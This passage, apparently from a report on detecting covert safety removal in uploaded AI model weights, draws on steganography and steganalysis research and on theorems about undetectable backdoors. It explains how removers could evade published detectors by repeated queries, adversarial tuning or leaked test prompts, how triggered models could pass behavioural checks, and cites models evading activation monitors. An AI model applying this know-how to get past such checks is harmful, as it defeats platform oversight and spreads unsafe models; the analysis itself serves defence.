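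Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, turned the same idea into a simpler formula, S-UNIWARD. Three filters measure the local detail W in the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions, and the distortion adds up the relative changes:

distortion = sum over all positions and directions of |W in the cover − W in the altered image| / (σ + |W in the cover|)

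With σ = 1, suppose a change shifts each of the three values by 1 at one position. In gravel, where all three might be 20, the distortion is 3/21, or 0.14. On a clean edge with the values 20, 0 and 0, it rises to 1/21 + 1 + 1, or 2.05, because the pixel is predictable in two directions.

S-UNIWARD and WOW were about equally hard to detect with the rich model, and both were clearly harder to detect than HUGO. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the detector's error on S-UNIWARD was 19.8%. The experiments used BOSSbase, the collection of 10,000 photographs that grew out of the contest.

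S-UNIWARD makes more changes than the minimum so that it can put them in better places. In an example from Luo and colleagues, it altered 7.65% of the pixels at 0.4 bits per pixel, compared with the theoretical minimum of about 6.3%.

### When tuning to one detector backfires

A hider who knows the detector's statistics can adjust the embedding costs until those statistics hardly change. Filler and Fridrich tried something like this in early 2011, optimizing the costs against a chosen set of features. Later that year, Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub found in *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to an Incomplete Cover Model* that a method tuned to one incomplete set of statistics can become easier to detect with others. The optimization reduces the disturbance that the chosen statistics measure but can increase disturbance elsewhere.

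HUGO had a related weakness despite the 12 million counts in its model. The model covered only differences of at most 90, and a simple test aimed at differences around and beyond that limit could exploit the gap. Holub and colleagues removed the weakness by raising the limit to 255, the largest difference possible in an eight-bit image.

The first version of S-UNIWARD, published in 2013, shows how large such a gap can be. Its designers included σ only to avoid dividing by zero and set it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. When they mapped the change probabilities, they noticed narrow streaks of alternating high and low values, although the picture itself did not vary so abruptly. A detector can approximately recalculate this map from the altered image, then compare the residuals of pixels that S-UNIWARD would probably change with those of pixels it would probably leave alone, using the second group as a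 reference. Holub and colleagues built a test on this principle with only 63 statistics.

| Version of S-UNIWARD | Error of the rich model (34,671 statistics) | Error of the targeted test (63 statistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, σ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| Corrected, σ = 1 | 19.8% | 45.2% |

A designer who relied on the rich model would have kept the original version, which looked very slightly safer. But the targeted test detected that version almost perfectly. The 20% error measured the performance of one detector and was little evidence of how well the method hid data.

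This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect covert safety removal. An edit tuned to score well on one published detector could become more conspicuous to another, and a platform could hold back some of its tests. But in the image case, Holub and colleagues knew where the second detector should look because they had designed the hiding method. They also repaired the method by changing a single constant. The corrected version is nearly safe from the targeted test and no easier for the rich model to detect, so a careful hider can fix overtuning.

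### Models of noise and the choice of images

The distortion values that HUGO, WOW and S-UNIWARD assign to pixel changes are educated guesses, later checked by experiment. In MiPOD, published in 2016, Vahid Sedighi, Rémi Cogranne and Fridrich tried to derive these values from a statistical model. They treated each pixel as a predictable value plus Gaussian noise, and estimated the strength of the noise from the surrounding pixels. The best detector for that model can be worked out mathematically, and MiPOD spreads the changes so that this detector performs as badly as possible. The Fisher information of a pixel falls with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation, so where the noise is twice as strong, a change gives the detector only a sixteenth as much information.

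MiPOD's guarantee applies only to images that fit its model, and photographs do not fit it exactly. In experiments, MiPOD was competitive with the best heuristic methods, including HILL, a 2014 design that smooths the penalties for changing each pixel so that changes cluster in textured areas.

The same three researchers also questioned ranking methods on a single collection of images. In *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016), they compared WOW, S-UNIWARD, HILL and MiPOD on BOSSbase and two other versions of it, and found that the ranking changed with the images. When they cropped the original photographs instead of shrinking them, the rich model detected all four methods almost equally well. On images that had once been JPEG files, WOW was the hardest to detect. They warned that designers who test on a single collection may produce methods that are "overoptimized and highly suboptimal" on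 others. A hider can therefore tune a method too closely to the cover images, as well as to the detector.

### Neural detectors

Until the mid-2010s, people chose the predictors and the statistics, but neural networks can learn them from pairs of innocent and altered images. According to Luo and colleagues, an early attempt in 2014 only matched the old SPAM detector, and in 2016 XuNet became the first network to outperform rich models. XuNet and its immediate successors still began with human-designed filters that suppressed the picture and brought out the noise.

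*Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), by Mehdi Boroumand, Mo Chen and Fridrich, presented SRNet, which also learns its filters. They reported the largest improvement on JPEG images. The network did even better when they gave it a map of where the hiding method was likely to make changes, so the hider's preference for certain pixels helped the detector.

On S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel, SRNet's error was 10.2%, about half the rich model's 19.8%. The comparison is not exact, because SRNet's images were 256 × 256 pixels, a quarter of the size of the rich model's. By the square root law, smaller images should make detection harder at the same payload per pixel, other things being equal. *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an unofficial rewrite of the program, had an error of 10.6%, so SRNet's result does not depend on one laboratory's software.

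Hiders also used neural networks. ASDL-GAN, the first network to learn its own penalty for changing each pixel, did worse than S-UNIWARD, but Luo and colleagues report that later networks outperformed the methods with hand-designed penalties. Other hiders now adjust their changes to mislead a particular neural detector.

### ALASKA

BOSS had used one hiding method, one payload and uncompressed greyscale images. The ALASKA organizers, who ran their contest in 2018 and 2019, wanted images closer to those people actually send, so they took colour JPEG files from many cameras, edited them in different ways and compressed them at different qualities. They used four hiding methods, and participants did not know which had been applied to a given image. The organizers scored each entry by its miss rate at a false positive rate of 5%, a stricter measure than average error.

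*Breaking ALASKA* (2019) describes the winning detector, built by Yassine Yousfi, Jan Butora, Fridrich and Quentin Giboulot. They trained many networks for different compression qualities and had some of them examine brightness and colour separately. The detector missed about a quarter of the altered images. The winners knew the candidate hiding methods and could generate training examples of each, so even this contest did not test detection of a new method.

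The second contest, ALASKA II, ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a public platform for data-analysis competitions, and attracted more than 1,000 teams. The score was a version of AUROC weighted toward low false positive rates. The best entry scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give 0.59. Luo and colleagues attribute the teams' success to networks first trained to recognize everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After further training on altered images, these networks outperformed SRNet, even though recognizing objects seems to have little in common with finding changes of one step in a JPEG file. The teams improved detection by adapting networks from another field, without a new theory of images.

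Another advance from the same period, Butora and Fridrich's reverse JPEG compatibility attack, published in late 2019, did not depend on large networks. Decompressing a JPEG saved at the highest quality settings produces very regular rounding errors, and almost any hidden change disturbs them. Butora and Fridrich used these errors to detect every hiding method they tried, even at small payloads. The attack works only at quality settings of 99 and 100. At those settings the cover has a rigid structure, much like the digits of π in Böhme's example, and following the usual advice to hide in textured areas does not help.

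### Costs written by language models

The most recent advances by hiders come from automating the design of costs. In *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, Wu and Wang (2025) had a language model rewrite the code that calculates the costs. They quickly screened the candidates with existing SRNet detectors, then trained a new SRNet against each promising one. The best candidates became starting points for the next round. Seven months later, in *Code-Level Cost Function Generation for Spatial Image Steganography*, Wang, Yi and Wu (2026) gave the language model access to 228 papers on steganography and a record of which earlier modifications had worked.

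The table compares detection error for several hiding methods on BOSSbase images of 256 × 256 pixels. A separate SRNet detector was trained for each method and payload.

| Hiding method | 0.4 bits per pixel | 0.1 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| WOW, original | 10.5% | 26.4% |
| WOW, redesigned by Wu and Wang's system | 13.9% | 29.1% |
| WOW, redesigned by Wang and colleagues' system | 14.2% | 31.9% |
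| S-UNIWARD, original | 11.4% | 32.5% |
| S-UNIWARD, redesigned by Wu and Wang's system | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| S-UNIWARD, redesigned by Wang and colleagues' system | 15.9% | 36.1% |
| HILL, original | 15.7% | 34.5% |
| HILL, redesigned by Wu and Wang's system | 16.5% | 35.6% |
| HILL, redesigned by Wang and colleagues' system | 20.4% | 38.8% |

The newer system found its best versions after generating 80 to 160 programs, more than half of which typically failed to run. This work used to take specialists years and can now be done with a modest amount of computing.

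Wang and colleagues ran the search at 0.4 bits per pixel on BOSSbase, but the gains carried over to lower payloads and to a second collection, BOWS2, so the programs are unlikely to be merely exploiting peculiarities of BOSSbase. On BOWS2 at 0.1 bits per pixel, the detection error for the redesigned HILL reached 48.5%, which means the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by only three percentage points.

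The new cost functions may still exploit peculiarities of SRNet. The search rewarded programs for evading SRNet, which also produced the final scores. Training a new copy of SRNet for each method rules out a trick that works against only one trained network, but not a weakness shared by all networks of this design. S-UNIWARD's first version passed a comparable check. Natural next tests would use a rich model, a network pretrained on ImageNet and a detector aimed at the new cost functions.

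The choice of photographs affected SRNet's error more than the redesign of HILL did. With HILL's original costs at 0.4 bits per pixel, the error was 15.7% on BOSSbase and 25.2% on BOWS2, a difference of more than nine percentage points. Redesigning HILL raised the error on BOSSbase by less than five points.

### Who gained

Detectors have clearly improved against every hiding method that stayed the same. The detection error for S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel fell from about 20% in 2014 to about 10% five years later, and HUGO lost most of its protection within months of becoming a target. Detection of a fixed method could not have got worse, since a warden can keep using an old detector if the new one is worse, but gains this large were not guaranteed. A message hidden in an image posted in 2014 is much easier to detect today, which is a reason to rescan old model uploads too.

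Hiders did not stand still, so it is fairer to compare strong methods of each period with strong detectors of the same period.

| Year | Hiding method at 0.4 bits per pixel | Detector | Image size | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | HUGO | Winning entry in BOSS | 512 × 512 | 19.7% |
| 2014 | S-UNIWARD | Rich model | 512 × 512 | 19.8% |
| 2019 | S-UNIWARD | SRNet | 256 × 256 | 10.2% |
| 2026 | Redesigned HILL | SRNet | 256 × 256 | 20.4% |

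The first and last errors, 15 years apart, are almost the same, but the later images have a quarter of the pixels, which makes detection harder. In the idealized model from the square root law, four times as many pixels at the same rate of change would double the distance between the two bell curves of detector scores, and an error of 20.4% would drop to about 5%. Real images do not scale so neatly, partly because shrinking a photograph makes neighbouring pixels less alike. The adjustment still suggests that detectors have improved more than hiding methods at large payloads. The 2026 comparison also favoured the hider, because the hiding method was new and the detector, SRNet, was seven years old.

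Hiders have done better than detectors at small payloads. In 2001, Fridrich, Goljan and Du considered digit replacement unsafe above 0.005 bits per pixel. Later, at 20 times that payload (0.1 bits per pixel), SRNet still had an error between 36% and 39% on the redesigned S-UNIWARD and HILL on BOSSbase. With an error that high, a detection result for a single image is weak evidence, although a warden who sees many such images would eventually notice. The main exception is high-quality JPEG files, where detectors succeeded because of the structure of the cover and not because of a better general method.

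It is hard to draw a reliable trend from these figures. Nearly all of them come from experiments that trained the detector on the same hiding method, payload and kind of photograph used in the test. Holub and colleagues call this setup artificial but justify it as a way to compare methods. The published record omits methods that hiders keep secret, so it overstates how quickly detectors catch up. Fridrich's group also contributed to hiding methods (WOW, S-UNIWARD and MiPOD), detection methods (rich models and SRNet) and the winning entries in both BOSS and the first ALASKA contest, so some of the alternation between advances in hiding and detection reflects one laboratory's research programme.

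The replies also came at an uneven pace. HUGO's main defeat took about seven months and the repair of S-UNIWARD less than a year, but the designs of 2012 to 2014 were still the standard hiding methods for testing SRNet in 2026. Detectors improved in bursts, when a contest concentrated effort on one target or when a technique arrived from elsewhere in machine learning. We therefore cannot use this record to predict how fast a detector for model weights will improve or decay. The record suggests only that a fixed method of safety removal will become easier to recognize once researchers have the method and plenty of examples to study.

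## Removers who know how the detector works

A remover can switch to a method that researchers haven't studied. The scanner, WeightWatch, the two-signal audit and TRACE have all been published, so a remover can read how each detector works before uploading a model. The detection rates in those papers come mostly from models made by people who had no reason to prepare for a detector.

### Kerckhoffs's principle for detectors

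Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key to a cipher has to stay secret. A key is short and can be replaced after a leak, but redesigning a cipher is slow. The same reasoning applies to detectors. Papers, former employees and the detector's own verdicts all reveal information about it, so a platform should judge a detector as if removers had read its full description.

Removers can have different degrees of access to the detector. Someone who has read only a published description knows what the detector measures, but not how it would score a particular model. Someone who can submit models and see the verdicts can also learn by trial and error. Someone with a full copy can test as many versions as they like without the platform learning of the failed attempts.

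With current weight detectors, a remover who has read a description of the detector has almost as much access as one who has the detector itself. Hurtado's audit applies two formulas to a suspect model and a public original, so a reader of the paper can build a close copy that differs mainly in its prompts and threshold. Neural detectors for images are harder to copy from a description because much of their behavior depends on weights learned in training.

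### What repeated queries reveal

The first BOWS contest (Break Our Watermarking System) shows how much an attacker can learn from a detector's yes-or-no answers alone. A European research network ran the contest from December 2005 to June 2006. Participants received three photographs containing watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify an image, and tried to make the watermarks unreadable while damaging the pictures as little as possible. They could upload an altered picture to a server, which reported whether the watermark was still readable. A remover who resubmits a model until a platform accepts it would be in a similar position.

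The organizers of the BOWS contest kept the watermarking algorithm secret for the first three months, and for six weeks nobody succeeded on all three pictures. The rules allowed damage equivalent to changing every pixel by about eight grey levels. Just before the disclosure, Westfeld entered pictures with 25% to 70% of the permitted damage, measured by the average squared change (*Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, 2006). After about 100,000 queries per picture, the damage was about 1/500 to 1/1,200 of the limit. Around 95% of the pixels were unchanged, and none differed by more than four grey levels.

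Westfeld began this series of queries nine days after the organizers disclosed the algorithm, so the contest does not cleanly separate how much the answers helped from how much the description did. The description mainly helped Westfeld avoid dead ends.

Two obstacles slowed the work without stopping it. First, the server sometimes gave contradictory answers in borderline cases, probably because of how it decoded the mark. This ruined Westfeld's first attempt, but a different approach succeeded. Second, the organizers limited the number of queries from each internet address. At the original limit of 40 a day, 100,000 queries from one address would have taken almost seven years. The organizers later raised the limit to 5,000 and then lowered it to 3,000, which still allows 100,000 queries in about a month. The effectiveness of such a limit also depends on how well the platform can stop one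 person from using many addresses or accounts.

Querying a model platform is more cumbersome. An eight-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so 100,000 uploads would total 1.6 million gigabytes, which a platform would notice. But nobody has measured how many queries a remover would need. A platform can't avoid revealing whether it accepts or rejects an upload, but it can withhold the score. Hurtado's audit reports two separate components, which would help a remover as much as they help a reviewer understand a flag.

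### Misleading a detector, then retraining it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, studied a hider with a full copy of the detector. The detector was a neural network they had trained on 250,000 JPEG photographs, each with and without a hidden message. The hider hid messages with J-UNIWARD but adjusted some of the changes to mislead this network. The payload was 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient, where coefficients are the numbers that a JPEG file stores for each block of the picture.

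| Detector | Error on ordinary hiding | Error on adjusted images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary hiding | 18.1% | 58.5% |
| Retrained for the kind of image in the column | 18.7% | 25.8% |

The original detector missed 99.6% of the adjusted images. Since it still flagged 17.5% of the images with nothing hidden in them, its average error was worse than guessing. Tang and colleagues then trained a new copy on adjusted versions of 150,000 other photographs. This eliminated about four-fifths of the increase in error, but the error remained seven percentage points higher than for ordinary hiding.

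Against retrained detectors, adjusting the images still let the hider send about 0.1 bits more per coefficient at the same risk. Adjusted images with 0.4 bits per coefficient were about as hard to detect as ordinary images with 0.3 bits, a message a third longer. The detectors' error on those ordinary images was 25.3%. The difference was also about 0.1 bits at payloads of 0.3 and 0.5 bits per coefficient.

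This advantage depended on limiting the adjustments. When Tang and colleagues adjusted many more of the changes than necessary, the original detector still failed, but the extra adjustments left their own traces, and a retrained detector had an error of 18.7%, the same as for ordinary hiding.

They also continued the contest for five rounds. In each round, the hider first misled the newest detector, raising its error to between 58% and 62%. The warden then retrained the detector on the new images, which recovered most of the lost accuracy and brought the error down to between 23% and 26%. The error depended mostly on which side had moved last.

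A platform would struggle to match this recovery. The image detector was retrained on 150,000 examples of exactly the kind of hiding it faced, whereas Hurtado's entire registry contains 273 models. The platform could make its own evasive models to train on, but each would cost far more to make than an altered photograph, and the platform would have to guess which methods removers were using.

### Why the order of moves matters

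Game theory studies situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Shi, Tondi and colleagues (2019) apply it to steganalysis in *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding*. The hider chooses how strongly to adjust images against a detector, and the warden chooses which strength to train on. They hid messages in BOSSbase photographs with S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel. The table shows the detector's average error when each side is limited to its two most extreme choices. The hider wants to raise this error, and the warden wants to lower it.

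| | Detector trained on ordinary hiding | Detector trained on strong adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiding | 20.9% | about 50% |
| Strong adjustment | 58.7% | 0.2% |

The order in which the warden and the hider choose is enough to change the detection error by 29 percentage points. If the warden chooses first and the hider sees the choice, the warden can do no better than 50% error, which is guessing. The hider adjusts strongly against the detector for ordinary hiding, for an error of 58.7%, and hides in the ordinary way against the other detector, for about 50%. If the hider chooses first, the warden picks the matching detector, and the hider can't raise the error above 20.9%.

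If the hider and the warden choose without seeing each other's choice, no fixed pair of choices is stable. Strong adjustment evades the detector for ordinary hiding, so the warden switches detectors. The hider then returns to ordinary hiding, the warden switches back, and the cycle repeats.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Here it requires both sides to choose at random, with the right odds. If the hider uses ordinary hiding with probability p, the two detectors have these errors:

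- trained on ordinary hiding: 20.9p + 58.7(1 − p)
- trained on strong adjustment: 50p + 0.2(1 − p)

The hider wants the two errors to be equal, so that the warden gains nothing by preferring either detector. Both are 33.5% when p is about 0.67. If the hider used ordinary hiding 80% of the time, the warden could always use the detector trained for it and cut the error to 28.5%. By the same reasoning, the warden should use that detector about 57% of the time, which holds the error at 33.5% whatever the hider does.

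Randomizing therefore protects the warden, who has to move first. The warden can announce both detectors and the odds of using each. Only the random choice of detector for each test needs to stay secret, and it serves as the key in Kerckhoffs's sense.

Shi and colleagues solved the game with 21 strengths on each side. Neither side had a stable fixed choice there either, and the error at equilibrium was 30.8%, or 29.0% with more closely spaced settings where the results changed fastest. A hider who anticipates the detector therefore raises the error by eight to ten percentage points in this game, far less than the 38 points gained against a warden who doesn't react.

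### Why hiders shouldn't always use the safest place

The same logic applies to where a hider makes changes. Methods from HUGO onwards concentrate changes where the image is least predictable, but a warden who knows this can concentrate on the same places. Pascal Schöttle and Rainer Böhme proved in 2012, for a cover with two positions, that a hider facing such a warden should sometimes use the more predictable one. Their warden could examine only one position. *Adaptive Steganography and Steganalysis with Fixed-Size Embedding* (Johnson, Schöttle and colleagues, 2015) removed that restriction. Following Kerckhoffs's principle strictly, it gave the warden unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the covers and of the probabilities with which the hider chooses positions.

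Suppose a cover has two bits. The first is 1 with probability 70% and the second with probability 80%, and the hider must flip exactly one. If the hider always flips the first bit, which is less predictable, the best detector has an error rate of 30%. Choosing between the two bits with equal probability raises the error rate to 31.5%. According to the formulas of Johnson and colleagues, the hider does best by flipping the first bit 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time, which raises the error rate to 33.2%.

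The warden's best strategy is also partly random. The warden always flags 00 and 01, never flags 11, and flags 10 in 80% of cases. Practical detectors always classify the same object the same way, and Johnson and colleagues show that this can be a disadvantage.

These exact solutions do not scale to real images. A detector for five binary digits must classify each of 32 possible covers, so there are more than four billion possible detectors. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) notes that formal games are often far from practice and that researchers can simulate the contest to look for an equilibrium instead.

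In *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, Bernard, Bas, Klein and Pevný simulate a hider who plays against every detector trained so far, not just the newest. The hider chooses the image that does best against the most dangerous of them. For J-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient, a neural detector's error rose from 7.1% to 20.7% after eight rounds. On higher-quality JPEG files, it rose from 23.4% to 49.2% after three rounds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A hider who prepares for many detectors can therefore gain a lasting advantage over the kind of detector in the simulation, but the result is weaker evidence about other kinds.

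### The one published test on weights

For model weights, Hurtado reports that an owner with full access defeated the two-signal audit while the model remained unsafe and lost little of its ability. The test covered only one model. It shows that the audit is not a durable safeguard by itself, but it does not show how often evasion would work or what it would require with a model 50 times larger.

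The test also stopped after the remover's move. In the image experiments, the detector looks worst at this point, before the warden has responded. Nobody has published the next step for weights, in which the defender studies evasive models and builds a detector for them. Hurtado withheld the altered weights for safety, which is reasonable but prevents other researchers from running their own detectors on them.

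Despite this result, the audit can still be useful against the many removers who use a standard tool and never think about a detector. But if a platform adopted the audit, removers would have a reason to prepare for it, so the detection rate is likely to be lower after deployment than the rate measured today.

### Secret and changing detectors

One defense is to keep the detector secret. The BOWS contest suggests that secrecy delays attackers, since nobody fully succeeded in the first six weeks. But the delay was only weeks, and Westfeld worked out where the watermark was stored before the organizers revealed it.

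Secrecy is also less useful if evading a known detector helps against an unknown one. Tang and colleagues tested their adjusted images on two detectors that the hider had not targeted. At 0.4 bits per coefficient, the detectors' error rates rose from 30.4% to 35.3% and from 36.2% to 38.1%. These small increases favour the hider, unlike the results for methods overtuned to a single set of statistics. For language models, Hurtado cites a study by McGuinness and colleagues in which models learned to evade activation monitors they had not encountered in training.

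Keeping a detector secret also hurts honest users. Outsiders cannot measure its false positive rate, and someone whose harmless fine-tune it flags has little basis for disputing the result.

Choosing the test at random avoids much of this. The platform can publish its detectors, let outsiders measure their errors, and keep secret only which ones it will apply to a given upload. If someone resubmits the same file, the platform should apply the same detectors, because otherwise a remover could keep resubmitting until a lenient test came up. Random inspection can also save money. Omego, Rahman and Nebel (2024), in *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, model a warden who pays to search and, at equilibrium, searches only some of the time. A platform could likewise run a cheap scan on every upload and an expensive comparison on a random share.

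### Several signals at once

If a platform can run all its detectors on every file, it doesn't need to choose between them. In the two-option game above, a warden who flagged anything that either detector flagged would have an error of at most about 21%, instead of 33.5%. But the hider can respond with a milder adjustment. Against that, the detector trained on ordinary hiding missed 92% of the images, and the one trained on strong adjustment missed nearly all of them. A third detector, trained on slight adjustment, missed only 31%.

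Extra signals help when they detect evasion methods that the existing signals miss, and the number of signals is a poor measure of this coverage. Hurtado's two signals complemented each other on models whose makers ignored the audit, but both failed on the model whose owner prepared for it. A platform should measure how often its signals fail together on evasive models, because independence on ordinary models is weak evidence of independence on evasive ones.

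The most useful addition may be a test of behaviour. Hurtado's evasive model still complied with harmful requests, so sending it such requests would have exposed it. A remover who disguises the weights and activations still needs the model to comply, because that is the purpose of the removal. The platform would need fresh, unpublished prompts, and the test would miss a model that complies only when a trigger is present.

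### Rescanning stored models

A platform that rescans stored files with newer detectors gets the last move on every old upload. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, whichever side moved last shifted the detection error in its favor by more than 30 percentage points in every round.

A light scan of two million models looks manageable. Messenger reports scan times of 10 to 40 seconds per model for models of up to nine billion parameters. At that rate, the scan would take one graphics processor 230 to 930 days, or a hundred processors two to nine days. Larger models and loading the files would add to this. Comparing weights with a reference is much slower, so a platform might do that only for popular models and those flagged by the light scan.

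Rescanning the archive with a new detector helps only if that detector can recognize the evasion. Image detectors recovered because they were trained on examples that had evaded them. The remover can also study each new detector and upload a new version to evade it, so the platform has an advantage on archived files but not on the newest ones.

Late detection also hurts a remover less than it hurts a prisoner with a secret message. The warden can punish the prisoners whenever he finds the message, but a remover who wants people to have an unrestricted model has succeeded once they download it. Deleting the upload stops new downloads from that page but leaves the copies on private machines. The platform can warn the accounts that downloaded the file and publish its hash so anyone with an exact copy can recognize it. Compressed copies will not match the hash, so the search for those has to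 start again.

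## Hidden triggers and changes no efficient test can find

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can make it comply with harmful requests from everyone, or only from people who know a secret input called a trigger. A platform can detect a model that complies with everyone by sending it harmful requests. A model with a trigger refuses those requests as an intact model would, so the weights become the main evidence. For some kinds of neural network, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a tester with all the weights still can't tell whether they contain a trigger.

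### Testing a model with unseen prompts

In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models complied with about 19% of unsafe requests and modified ones with about 74%. Suppose that every intact and every stripped model had exactly these rates, and that each answer were independent of the others. If a platform sent 20 prompts, an intact model would comply with 3.8 of them on average and a stripped one with 14.8. The chance that a model with compliance rate p complies with exactly k prompts is:

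C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 20. Adding up these chances gives the error rates for different thresholds.

| Flag a model that complies with at least | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 prompts | 99.97% | 2.4% |
| 10 of 20 prompts | 99.5% | 0.17% |
| 12 of 20 prompts | 94.8% | 0.006% |

With a threshold of ten, the test would miss about one stripped model in 180 and flag about one intact model in 580.

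Real models vary more than this calculation assumes. A stripped model that complied with 63% of requests, one standard deviation below the average in Sokhansanj's sample, would escape the same test 8% of the time. The test would also have a 22% chance of flagging the small DeepSeek release, an unmodified model that complied with 39% of requests. A platform with a reference model can avoid many such false alarms by sending both models the same prompts and comparing their answers. The prompts should cover many subjects, because a model tends to respond similarly to prompts about the same subject.

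A behavioural test does not depend on what the weights and activations look like, so 20 prompts would almost certainly expose DarkIdol, the highly compliant fine-tune that Messenger's scanner missed.

The test is much weaker if the remover knows the prompts. Suppose the platform draws its 20 prompts from a large pool, and the remover has prepared the model to refuse half of that pool. If the model complies with 74% of the rest, it complies with 37% overall, and the threshold of ten catches it only 17% of the time. If the whole pool has leaked, the test catches nothing. Writing new prompts for each test restores the original odds, unless the model has also learned to refuse unfamiliar harmful requests. But a model that refuses harmful requests in general is useless to people who want an unrestricted one, unless they have a trigger.

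### Why spot checks miss a trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could plant a trigger that makes the model approve any application with a particular small alteration, and the check would probably miss it because ordinary applications are very unlikely to contain that alteration.

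Guessing is hopeless if the trigger is long enough. There are about 141 trillion sequences of ten letters, so a tester who tried a million a second would need up to four and a half years to try them all. A tester with access to the weights may do better, as WeightWatch did in most of its experiments, but nobody had tried to hide those triggers from it.

### Two meanings of undetectable

Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights, so an honest trainer could end up with any of many models. A trainer who plants a trigger draws from a different distribution of models. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the honest and dishonest trainers produce the model x, the total variation distance between the distributions is:

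distance = ½ × sum over all models x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

This distance equals the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate that any test can achieve, however long it runs. Cachin's bound puts an upper limit on the same gap. A trigger is statistically undetectable if the distance is close to zero.

A trigger is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can detect it noticeably better than guessing, even though a test with unlimited time might. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In encryption, for example, a program can stretch a 128-bit secret key into a million bits that look like coin tosses. Someone who tried all 2¹²⁸ keys could distinguish these bits from real coin tosses, but nobody has enough time to do that.

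What the tester can see also matters. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights.

### The theorems of 2022

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable trigger in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. No efficient tester without the attacker's key can find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to carry out but hard to reverse. Having the weights would not help the tester find such an input, but the tester might be able to tell from them that someone had tampered with the model.

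Their white-box theorems cover two much simpler kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. One kind applies a cosine to the output of this layer, and the other replaces negative numbers with zero. In both cases, someone with the key can change a classification by altering the input slightly, and no efficient test can detect the trigger, even with access to all the weights and training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. Developers usually train the random starting weights, and the paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable trigger could survive that training.

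For the cosine networks, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. These problems involve finding unusually short distances between the points. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

### Sparse PCA

The proof for the other kind of network assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of data varies most. In the sparse version, only a few of the measured quantities contribute to that direction, and the tester has to decide whether such a direction exists.

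Suppose a tester has 10,000 samples, each a list of 10,000 numbers. In ordinary data, all the numbers are independent, with a variance of 1. In the altered data, 20 positions share a weak common signal, which raises the variance along one direction from 1 to 1.3. A tester who knew the direction could easily measure the increase, because the variance estimated from 10,000 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and the increase of 0.3 is 21 times that.

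A tester who doesn't know the direction could check each position separately, but the signal raises the variance at each of the 20 positions by only 0.3/20 = 0.015, about one standard deviation of the estimate. Around 1,400 of the other positions will have estimates at least that high by chance. Ordinary PCA doesn't help either, because with this much data it reveals a direction only if the variance along it is above about 2.

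The tester could instead try every set of 20 positions. The true set would stand out, but there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets. Researchers believe that when a signal is weak and sparse enough, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing as the data grow. Their evidence comes partly from planted clique, the problem of detecting a small group of people who all know each other in a large network of random acquaintances. An efficient test for sparse PCA in this range would also solve planted clique, and no one has found an efficient way to do that in decades.

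In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended a guarantee based on sparse PCA to pretrained image classifiers. They had to define the distribution of clean models for these classifiers themselves.

### A trigger that unlimited computing can't reveal

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a statistical result for networks with many layers. Their theorem has three conditions:

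- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It compresses n inputs into a much smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The later layers have bounded distortion. If two points enter these layers a distance of 1 apart, their outputs must be at least some distance α and at most some distance β apart. The distortion is β/α.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

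Under these conditions, the total variation distance between honest and tampered models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 numbers, the bound is about 0.1, so no test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than about ten percentage points. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that achieves a gap of about this size, so the limit is nearly exact.

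The key lets its holder change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. Someone could use this to make an image-matching system treat two different pictures as equivalent. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, provided that lattice problems are hard. The theorem measures the key holder's advantage as the smallest distance that anyone else can achieve, divided by the largest distance that the key holder needs. It is at least about:

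2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

With n = 10,000, m = 100 and a distortion of 10, the advantage is about 10²⁶.

A trigger can be invisible even to a tester with unlimited time because honest models of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs, though nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one mainly in knowing the key. An honest trainer could use the same knowledge to prove who trained a model.

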